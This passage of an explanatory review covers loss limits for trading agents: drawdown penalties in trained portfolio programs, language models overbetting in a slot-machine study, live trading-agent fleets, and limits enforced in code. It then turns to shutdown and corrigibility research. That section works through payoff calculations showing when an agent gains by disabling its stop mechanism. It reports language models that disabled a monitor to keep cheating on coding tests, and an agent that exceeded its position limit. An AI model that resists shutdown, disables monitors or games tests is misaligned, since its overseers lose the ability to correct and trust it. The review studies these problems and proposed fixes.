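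| Trained with a reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% | 23% |
| Trained with the safety term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% | 25% |
| Simple rule applied each day, no training | 0% | 0% | 58% | 21% |

Replacing the penalty with the safety term cut violations from 33.4% of days to 4.8%. Yıldız and colleagues say this is because a penalty lets the program trade violations for returns, while the safety term promotes compliance directly. But their training objective also adds the safety term to the return with a chosen weight, so the difference is less sharp than they suggest. With that weight set to 0.01, violations rose to 22.9%. They tried several weights for the safety term but report only one for the penalty, so a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

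The program still broke the rules on about a quarter of crisis days, mostly by holding too many shares. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of these violations to the model's delay in detecting that the market had changed. The one-quarter figure is imprecise because the test period contained only 97 crisis days and results varied widely across the five trained copies.

The simple rule did better than the trained program on every measure in the table. It started with equal amounts in the ten funds and changed them just enough to satisfy the day's limits. Yıldız and colleagues accept that a real fund would need a check of this kind whatever its program had learned. They argue that training still helps because a program that already follows most of the rules needs fewer corrections. They did not test a trained program together with such a check. Their test also left out trading costs,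 which would have hurt the unrestricted programs most because they traded far more often.

The effect of a penalty also depends on what it penalises. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) compared penalties for a program that divided money between cash and a fund tracking the largest American companies. One version was penalised every day in proportion to its current drawdown. In a test on prices from 2020 to 2022, its largest drawdown was 9.5%, compared with 34.1% for buying and holding the fund, but it earned only 5.9% in total. The paper's own method penalises only increases in the drawdown, and does so more heavily when the market is volatile. It earned 27.6%, with a largest drawdown of 18.5%.

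A daily penalty on drawdown can add up to a very large total when the drawdown is long. If a portfolio falls 10% below its peak and stays there for 100 days, the daily penalty applies 100 times, while a penalty on increases in drawdown applies only to the original fall. An agent that expects the daily penalty has a strong reason to avoid shares from the start.

The drawdown penalty probably contributed little to the better result of Duong and Huynh's method. At the normal setting, the penalty for a 10-point increase in drawdown lowers the reward by 0.005, while the loss itself lowers it by about 0.105. Even in the most volatile markets, the penalty is only about an eighth of the loss. A fixed rule based on trend and volatility determined 60% of the program's position and could bet against the market in a crisis. Over five training runs, a different learning algorithm with no drawdown penalty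 had smaller drawdowns on average, although it earned less.

Orra and colleagues tested their filter more directly by removing it. On 30 large American stocks, from January 2024 to September 2025, the complete program earned 54.0% with a largest drawdown of 18.0%. Without the filter, it earned 53.0% with a largest drawdown of 25.9%. The largest drawdown was thus nearly a third smaller with the filter, with no apparent loss of return, even after trading fees. From their description, this comparison seems to have removed the small training penalty too, so it can't separate the two effects.

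The filter reduced risk but did not guarantee that the drawdown would stay within the limit. In Taiwan, the complete program still had a drawdown of 28.4%, compared with 33.8% from buying and holding the same stocks. That was above every limit, from 5% to 20%, that Orra and colleagues tried in a separate test on the American stocks.

Their program's inputs may also have made the filter harder to plan for. The program receives its cash, its shares, current prices and eight indicators for each stock, but not the portfolio's previous peak value. Two portfolios with identical inputs can therefore have different drawdowns, and the filter may allow a trade in one and block it in the other. Duong and Huynh gave their program the current drawdown as an input. Doing the same here would let the program take its distance from the limit into account and reduce its risk before the filter does.

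## Language-model agents with loss limits enforced outside the model

A language-model agent gets most of its instructions as text, whereas the trading program with the drawdown filter learned its behaviour from data. The agent's owner describes a strategy and some limits in a prompt, the model generates text describing the next step, and the surrounding software turns that text into an action. The owner can put a loss limit in the prompt, in the software or in both.

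### Models playing a losing game

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average and the best choice was not to play. Every bet was $10 in one version of the game, while in the other the model chose any whole number of dollars from 5 to 100 each round. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, under 32 prompts.

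With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, the range was 5% to 72%. The highest figure came from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-9B, and all six are now far behind the best models. (Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour and don't claim that the models feel a craving.)

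After a loss, models that could choose their bets raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%, compared with 10% under fixed bets. The 58% overstates how much they chased losses. Someone who loses $25 out of $100 and bets $25 again has raised the share by a third without raising the bet. Lee and colleagues also count any fall in the share as zero, so random variation raises the average. By the same measure, the share rose by 28% after wins.

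An experiment with LLaMA gives clearer evidence:

| Who sets the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% |

The model usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new stake after losing. The $70 stake isn't an entirely fair comparison, since losing it leaves too little for another bet of that size. In a repeat of the comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, so part of the gap comes from games in which it never bet.

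Any bet was a mistake in this game, so a larger bet after a loss doesn't show that the model had abandoned a plan. A change in its stated goal is better evidence. In a second game, models chose between stopping and three investments that lost money on average. Some prompts asked the model to set its own profit goal, and in 25% to 37% of those games it stated a goal and later raised it. The bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. Like the currency traders who moved their loss limits, these models set a stopping rule and then changed it. But in the slot-machine game, an explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets in every model that had such a gap.

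### Two fleets of trading agents

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of trading agents that their own laboratory built and ran. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second began in June and has had 500 to 599 agents, about a hundred of them active at a time. They trade mostly with simulated money at live prices, using perpetual futures, which let them take positions larger than the money they put up. Only 16% of accounts in the first fleet finished with a profit, and the second fleet had lost $217,000 by late July.

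In the second fleet, leverage depended mainly on the settings users chose. Each step on a five-point risk slider raised it by 0.425. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, although volatility differed almost sixfold between them. Forced closures, which happen when losses use up the money behind a position, therefore rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the most volatile. Recent profits and losses had no comparable effect on leverage, so these agents did not show the pattern from the slot machine.

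How the software listed assets affected what the agents bought. It showed them only the three that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which it left out.

Barton and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software determined behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. The live record can't fully support this because it allows little comparison between models. One model ran the whole first fleet, and another ran 86 of the 91 agents active in the second on a day in July. A replay of 416 recorded situations with three leading models provides better support, as it found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

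The agents were poor at closing positions. About 43% of the second fleet's 6,400 closed positions had been up at least 3% within a day of opening, and almost half of those ended with a loss. Barton and colleagues found that closing positions at a preset 2% loss or 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. This rule beat every discretionary exit policy they measured. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding 205 forced closures.

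None of the 16 exit policies tested made the fleet profitable, and the best still lost about 0.1% per position. Kaminski and Lo's stopping premium implies that leaving a strategy that loses money raises the average return even if the exit signal predicts nothing, so the same exit might not help a profitable strategy. The simulated accounts also filled orders at the current price, while real traders often get worse prices in a fast market, so the results make stop-losses look better than they are.

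### A company's record of its own agents

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report much better discipline. They work for Hygentra, which offers trading agents, and the four agents they studied are the company's own, but it has published the trade log so that others can repeat the calculations. The study covers 2,627 positions closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. About 82% were simulated at live prices, and the rest involved real orders. The average trade gained 0.05% after fees, and one of the four agents lost money.

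The model chose a stop for each position, and separate software was responsible for closing the position there. Naja and colleagues report that 97.5% of gross loss fell within the declared stops, which is mainly evidence that the software worked. This figure is a share of the amount lost, so if a position with a 1% stop loses 1.2%, 1 percentage point counts as inside the stop and 0.2 points count as outside. Depending on the agent, between 23% and 51% of losing trades closed beyond the stop, but typically by only 0.015 percentage points.

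They also report that risk did not rise after losses. The median stop was no wider after one or two losses than after a win, and one agent's was narrower. But about 89% of the records don't include position size. An agent that doubled its position after a loss and kept a 1% stop would risk twice as much money and still pass this test. The slot-machine models could increase their risk in this way, by placing larger bets.

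The test for more frequent trading after losses is also weak. It compares the share of trades opened after a loss with the share of all trades that lost. If an agent holds one position at a time, every trade after the first follows exactly one earlier trade, so the two shares are nearly equal however quickly the agent trades after losing. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, which gives the test some power, but it still can't show that they waited as long after losses as after wins.

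Naja and colleagues disclose two exceptions. The agents' prompts set a maximum of five open positions, but one agent reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting also disabled the software that executed stops and profit targets. One agent's entire profit came from positions that closed outside its own exit rules, most of them during that period, so a failure of the controls can improve a trading record.

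### Limits in prompts and limits in code

A loss limit in a prompt works only if the model identifies when it applies, calculates the loss correctly and puts the limit ahead of its other instructions. A hard gate enforces the limit in separate code, which can read the account balance, compare it with a fixed number and reject the order regardless of the model's reasoning.

Barton and colleagues tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to state how far the price could move before a forced closure. The agents did this in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes. Forced closure ended 5.8% of the positions with the statement and 1.2% of those without it, which Barton and colleagues attribute to aggressive agents being more likely to make the statement. Changing an agent's instructions doesn't always change its behaviour either. One agent opened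 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its instructions, and was still citing it three weeks later.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on a prediction market for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, and the only limits that held were in code, including a 15% cap on any one market.

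Loss limits enforced in code can also fail. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the second fleet had no protective stop, because the software opened the position first and then hit a quota when it tried to add the stop. Barton and colleagues recommend using a single order to open a position together with its stop.

Telling a model what the code has blocked may still be useful. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested this in a simulated trading system whose risk software reduces or blocks the model's proposals and then sends it a report. Accurate reports improved returns for some models and calibration for others. In some cases, though, models earned more over the short test with false reports or none. When choosing among 51 American stocks, a model justified each large holding separately even though the prices moved together,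 and the risk software had to reduce those holdings.

Many published designs leave loss control to the model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the language model. FinMem, for example, becomes more cautious after poor results but has no set loss at which it must sell. A stop-loss that depends on the model can't act until the model makes its next decision. In TradingAgents, a popular system, each decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration.

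Seven of the 15 agents have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The missing limits are less of a concern because none of that code can place orders, but anyone who connects it to a broker will need to add them.

### One order and five checks

Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent, a prediction-market system that separates forecasting from trading. A language model can estimate the probability that a contract will pay out, and ordinary code sets the stake and determines whether to place the order.

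On 20 March 2026, the system considered a contract that would pay $1 if crude oil futures did not settle at $100 or more by the end of the month. The contract cost 34.6 cents, and the system estimated an 82% chance that it would pay. The Kelly formula gives the stake that maximises long-run growth if that estimate is right:

(0.82 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 72.5% of the account

Because the probability is only an estimate, the system stakes a quarter of this. That is 18.1%, or $1,812 of a $10,000 account.

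The code then applies five checks. Wang and colleagues don't give the thresholds, so the limits below are illustrative. Suppose the account is worth $10,000, down from a peak of $11,000, and has $3,000 in other positions, none on oil.

| What the code checks | Assumed limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trade | $2,000 | $1,812 | Pass |
| Total in open positions | $6,000 | $4,812 | Pass |
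| Total on the same event | $2,500 | $1,812 | Pass |
| Loss on the position | Close after a 50% loss | No loss yet | Pass |
| Fall from the account's peak | No new positions after a 20% fall | 9.1% | Pass |

The code also rejects orders based on old data and orders for contracts outside an approved list. If an order passes these checks, the code sends it with an instruction to fill it immediately or cancel it. The stop-loss still applies afterwards, so under these limits the code would try to sell if the contract fell to 17.3 cents.

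Now suppose oil jumps above $100 and the contract becomes worthless before the code can sell it. The account falls to $8,188, 25.6% below its peak. The drawdown halt then blocks all new positions, regardless of the model's confidence in the next one. The account can still recover through positions that are already open. If there are none, it cannot trade again until someone changes the limit or resets the peak, much like the fund that reached its floor.

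The limits cap what the account can lose on a bad estimate, but none of the five checks tests whether the 82% estimate was reasonable. The market price implied a probability of about 35%, and the system's notes included a warning that it had found little outside news evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested the trading rules on archived forecasts. Staking $10 on each of 58 forecasts that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked. The system's filters left 42 trades, which lost 4.7% at $10 each but gained 15.9% with the system's own stakes, so the profit came from the choice of stakes. The test did not use the stop-loss, because it held positions until the contracts settled or until a fixed valuation date. They report no separate test of the drawdown halt.

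### Permissions that can only tighten

Agents that send payments or edit databases can also cause losses, often without an account balance that shows the damage. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate for agents in general. It allows an action only if:

S ≥ B + ε

S is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, B is an estimated upper bound on risks not visible in the action itself, and ε is a safety margin. B rises if the agent's behaviour drifts, if its decisions treat groups of people differently, or if a series of harmless-looking actions forms a dangerous pattern. For example, five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same account may be an attempt to avoid a reporting threshold, even though each transfer may look normal.

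Each action goes through several checks, and no check can reverse an earlier refusal. While the agent works, a separate controller can keep its limits the same, tighten them, or stop the agent, but it can't loosen them. Marín and Chaudhary want to prevent attackers from manipulating the system into relaxing its limits.

A controller that can only tighten limits accumulates false alarms. If it has a 1% chance each day of tightening a limit unnecessarily, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 days is 63%. It can't loosen the limit when the problem passes, so someone else must restore the permission. A drawdown floor, by contrast, lets a fund above the floor take more risk as it recovers. A plan made under a tighten-only rule can still be time-consistent, but it has to allow for the chance that a permission available today will be gone later.

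Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted move, since stopping the agent is always permitted. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent can keep working safely. They wrote a software library and worked through two attack scenarios mathematically, but left quantitative testing for later.

### Putting a price on each action

Software could also penalize an agent for the risk of each action. For the penalties to favour consistent choices over time, the penalty for an action today has to include the penalties for the choices it may lead to, as in nested risk measures.

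Suppose an agent is updating a database, and one update in ten runs into a fault. The agent can then undo the update, which costs $300, or carry on, which has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The software prices each option by the average cost in the worst tenth of cases:

| Response to a fault | Priced once, at the start | Priced when the fault occurs | Nested price at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
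| Undo the update | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Carry on | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent does a single calculation at the start, it plans to carry on after a fault, because the damage happens in only 1% of all updates. If it applies the same method once a fault has occurred, it chooses to undo the update. Under the nested price, undoing the update is the better choice at both times, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. This caution is expensive, since carrying on after a fault costs only $100 on average.

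A language model might ignore a penalty stated in its prompt, just as it might ignore a limit. Separate code would therefore have to compare the penalties and block actions whose penalties are too high. That code would also need reasonable estimates of how likely each kind of damage is, which are hard to get for open-ended work. Coache and Jaimungal tested nested risk measures on problems where the possible actions and costs were much easier to define than in most office work.

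## An agent that expects to be stopped

The agent in the one-bet example avoided the stop-out by playing safe. An agent can also avoid a stop by interfering with the rule. A loss limit in separate code protects the owner only while the code stays in place, and an agent that plans ahead may gain by removing it.

Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it carries on and 0 if its owner stops it, which happens with probability q. The agent can prevent the stop, but doing so reduces its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − q) if it leaves the stop possible and 9 if it prevents it, so the agent prevents the stop whenever q exceeds 0.1.

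The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to reach this result. Its objective never changes, so its plan is time-consistent. In Strotz's terms the agent is pre-committing, because it accepts a loss now to protect its first plan from a later change. Pre-commitment looked prudent when a saver used it to constrain a future self, but here the agent uses it to constrain its owner. A naive agent would leave the rule alone because it wouldn't foresee being stopped.

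Researchers disagree about how many agents have this incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, including transitive preferences, a preference for higher chances of better results, and planning backward from the last decision. An agent that meets all six assumptions will act on its preferences between the results of being stopped and carrying on, and many agents plausibly expect to achieve more by carrying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a separate argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which is based on theorems about most possible goals. The paper objects that we can infer little about a particular agent's behaviour from a fact about most goals, and that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

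### Compensating the agent for a stop

An owner could pay the agent 10 whenever it is stopped. Leaving the rule alone is then worth 10 for any value of q, while preventing the stop is worth 9, so the agent never gains by preventing it.

The payment has to be close to 10. If it is s, the agent prevents the stop when q × (10 − s) is more than 1. If the agent could also give up 1 to cause a stop, it would do so when (1 − q) × (s − 10) is more than 1. Any payment between 9 and 11 avoids both problems here, but this range narrows towards 10 as the agent has to give up less to interfere. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved more generally in *Corrigibility* that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if its payoff for being shut down is too low, and a reason to cause shutdown if that payoff is too high. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct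 it or shut it down.

A fixed payment for being stopped also becomes outdated when the value of carrying on changes. Suppose the payment is set at 10 to match the value of carrying on, and losses then reduce that value to 4. The agent would now pay 1 to bring about its own stop, unless the chance of a stop, q, is already above 83%. If a windfall instead raises the value to 30, the agent would pay 1 to prevent a stop whenever q is above 5%.

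Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the payment to match what the agent currently expects. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, developed the approach from an idea he had in 2010. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent takes an action a, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its objective is:

U = U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a) if there is

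f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the normal objective, U_S is one that rewards shutting down, and f(a) is the compensating payment. After someone presses the button, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it does whatever is best under U_S and shuts down. Before then, it acts exactly as an agent with objective U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

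The objective therefore changes at the trigger by design. If we judge by U_N alone, the agent abandons its plan when someone presses the button, much like the bettor who, after a third loss, cared only about avoiding more. That bettor would have paid to avoid the change if they had foreseen it, but the compensated agent wouldn't, because the compensation makes being pressed and not being pressed equally good in advance. When the state includes whether the button has been pressed, U is a single objective and the plan is time-consistent.

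### What the payment leaves out

An agent that is indifferent to a stop has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. If it can earn 10.01 by giving up the mechanism, the compensating payment also rises to 10.01, so giving it up is better for any value of q. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice however small the gain is and however low the result scores under U_S. In their example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would accept no extra cost or delay to make the machines obey a shutdown command. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

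The compensation also gives the agent a reason to arrange for a stop after bad news. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first arranges for tails to trigger a button press, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula puts the value of carrying on at 10 and sets the compensation at 10 too. The agent would give up almost 5 to make this arrangement, although doing so doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of "managing the news".

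A loss trigger creates the same link without any action by the agent. If the owner stops the agent after any lost bet, "no press" implies that the agent won. A bet that wins 10 then scores 10 even with a 1% chance of winning, so the agent prefers it to a certain gain of 1. This kind of compensation would remove the caution that a stop-out normally produces.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but leave the details to later work. With that change, the payment would depend on what the agent would have earned if nobody had stopped it, including after a loss. They consider the agent's indifference to its stop mechanism harder to fix because it follows from the balancing that makes the method work.

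They also reject adding penalties for interference. A penalty applies only to what its definition covers, so the agent still has a reason to look for interference that the definition missed. They think designers should build agents that have no reason to resist being stopped, rather than agents that want to resist but can't. By this standard, a hard gate around an agent that would gain by removing it is weak, even if the gate has never failed.

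*Corrigibility* sets five requirements. The agent must shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, build only agents that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a broad class of environments where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards. It proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task. In the example, an agent that always put keeping the stop mechanism first would refuse the extra 0.01. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use a lot of resources checking it repeatedly.

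### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

An agent can learn to avoid stops from past ones, without planning for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out for a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the outdoor boxes more.

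They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a different policy for a while. In effect, they want the agent to stay naive about interruptions, so they call it safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions.

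Whether it does depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate for the next step:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually takes

Suppose the agent first decides whether to give up 1 unit of reward to prevent interruptions. At the next step it can continue and receive 10, but if it hasn't prevented interruptions, the operator stops it with probability q. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to allowing interruptions because it uses the value of the best next action, even when the agent was forced to stop. Sarsa includes the forced stops, so its estimate is 10 × (1 − q), and the agent learns to prevent interruptions when q exceeds 0.1. Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa updates its estimates using an action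 drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action, so the value is again 10.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible, while ordinary Sarsa is not. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so some presses of the stop button have to fail at first, though the chance that a press works can rise slowly towards 100%. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, that chance is 1 − 1/log(t) at step t, so about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

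The result has other limits:

- It describes what the agent learns in the long run, and says little about its behaviour along the way.
- The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown.
- If the stop is an event in the environment, so that choosing to carry on sometimes leads to 0, Q-learning also learns to prevent it.
- Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. That family includes many of the methods used to train language models.
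- Someone who stops a robot every night at 2 a.m. wants it to prepare for the interruption, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

They also studied an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average shortfall shrinks to zero over time. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. But a Q-learning agent that could earn 10.01 by giving up the stop mechanism would still do so, because the method only makes it ignore interruptions.

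### Uncertainty about what the human wants

An agent has a reason to keep its off switch if a human's decision to press it gives the agent useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

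Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 15 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 10 on average, as before. If the human knows which case is true and stops the robot only in the bad one, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12. Disabling the switch reduces the value of acting by 1, to 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone despite the 20% chance of being stopped. It would also refuse to give up the switch for any gain below 2, a test that the compensated agent failed.

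This depends on the human choosing well. If stops came at random 20% of the time, leaving the switch alone would be worth 8, and the robot would disable it. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, leaving the switch alone is worth 12 − 14e, so the robot disables it when e is above about 21%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more certain that the plan is good. At 98% confidence, it is about 8%.

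Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and argue that deferring to the human isn't always right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives.

That doesn't help if the robot's idea of what the human wants is wrong from the start. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection, using an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect it to respond to their complaints. The agent might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most, but it would still resist a shutdown that stopped it from drugging them. In the example, a robot that gives the bad case no chance will treat every press as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's goal is to maximise human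 utility, so their theorem can't resolve the objection. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls building a robot with that goal a difficult open problem, and adds that the robot may not defer if it and the human each have only part of the relevant information.

### No preference between a short run and a long one

The compensating reward has to balance exactly because it makes the agent rank stopping against continuing. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't rank the two. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does until shutdown. The agent prefers some five-hour runs to others, but has no preference between a five-hour run and a six-hour one, however good either is. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

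Such preferences are incomplete, and they are common in people. Someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If pistachio and mint were exactly equal in value, that person would also always choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio.

Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule called Neutrality+. When two options leave the same trajectory lengths possible, the agent chooses the one with the higher value of:

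Σ over lengths l of u(option | l)

Here u(option | l) is the option's expected utility if the run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum. In the example, leaving the rule alone scores 0 for a short run plus 10 for a long one. Paying 1 to make a stop less likely scores −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent doesn't pay at any value of q. (The rule covers this choice only if some chance of a stop remains after the agent pays.)

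The agent still gives up the stop mechanism in exchange for 0.01, because both terms rise and the total becomes 10.02. Thornley limits his claim to agents that don't resist shutdown and leaves out the further requirement that they repair safety measures.

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. They played the same grid many times without remembering their earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earned:

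λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that collects everything it can in the second round earns 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that can't remember its last choice does best by choosing at random. The 2025 agents learned to choose at random and to collect coins effectively at each length, but they were very simple programs, each trained on a single grid.

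Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With the two training algorithms they used, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, 11% and 18% above agents trained in the ordinary way, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing evenly between two run lengths. The usefulness score counts coins as a share of what is available at the chosen length. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, an agent that chooses evenly gets full marks but collects 3 on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 4.

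The closest test to the example used language models that could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large drops, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never do so.

Hudson's main objection to the proposal is that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose a stop is 99.9% likely, and the agent can spend 1 now to gain 3 later if it survives. Spending raises the sum from 10 to 11 (−1 if stopped plus 12 if not), so the agent spends the 1 and almost always wastes it. Cullen and colleagues say the agent takes the probabilities of the lengths as fixed but not necessarily equal, so a designer could give unlikely lengths less weight. But fixed weights don't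 change when a shutdown command suddenly changes the odds.

Another worry is that traders could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, and the agent might complete its preferences as a result. Thornley replies that resolute choice prevents this exploitation. The proposal depends only on whether designers can train agents to choose resolutely, not on whether doing so is rational.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

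Hudson's own method can be applied to nearly any goal. The agent gets the option to refuse a stop, or any other change to its goal, at no cost. Each action therefore includes a decision to accept or refuse, and the agent receives this reward for it:

R(s, a, accept or refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts

Q is the long-run value of the action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses. δ is a small bonus. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses the action, and cares only about the current step. With q at 50% and δ at 0.1, the example becomes:

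| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on, accept a stop | 5 | 10.1 |
| Pay to prevent a stop, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Pay to prevent a stop, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent that can freely refuse a stop has no reason to give anything up to prevent one, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent therefore carries on with its task and accepts a stop if one comes. The method also avoids the problem with the coin toss, because the reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused, and refusing a stop doesn't change the result of the toss. Hudson proved that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone requests a change, provided that the agent's surroundings don't respond to its goal.

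In a simulated grid where shutdown requests came 90% of the time, agents trained this way accepted a shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, compared with fewer than 10% for agents trained by four other methods. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the method changes how an agent responds to correction, not its original goal. The language-model test changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training would do.

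The strongest objection is that the reward discourages interference only when the agent loses something by interfering. If an action disables the stop mechanism without losing the agent anything, it is as good for the agent as one that leaves the mechanism working, and if it also earns an extra 0.01, it is better. Hudson acknowledges both gaps and recommends designing the mechanism so that the agent always loses something by disrupting it. For side effects, he points to research on agents that prefer cautious actions. His extension for agents that create other agents adds a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from creating one that resists correction. The designer then needs a list of the actions that would create such an agent, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

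## Stock exchanges that halt trading after a fall

The best-known stock exchange rule that responds to losses is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares once a leading index has fallen far enough in one day. Traders can't disable the rule, but they can sell before it takes effect. If enough of them sell because they fear a halt, they push the index closer to the level that triggers one.

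### The American triggers

On 19 October 1987, known as Black Monday, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20%. A presidential commission recommended circuit breakers, and American exchanges adopted them in 1988. These pauses in trading were meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

The current triggers depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives these rules:

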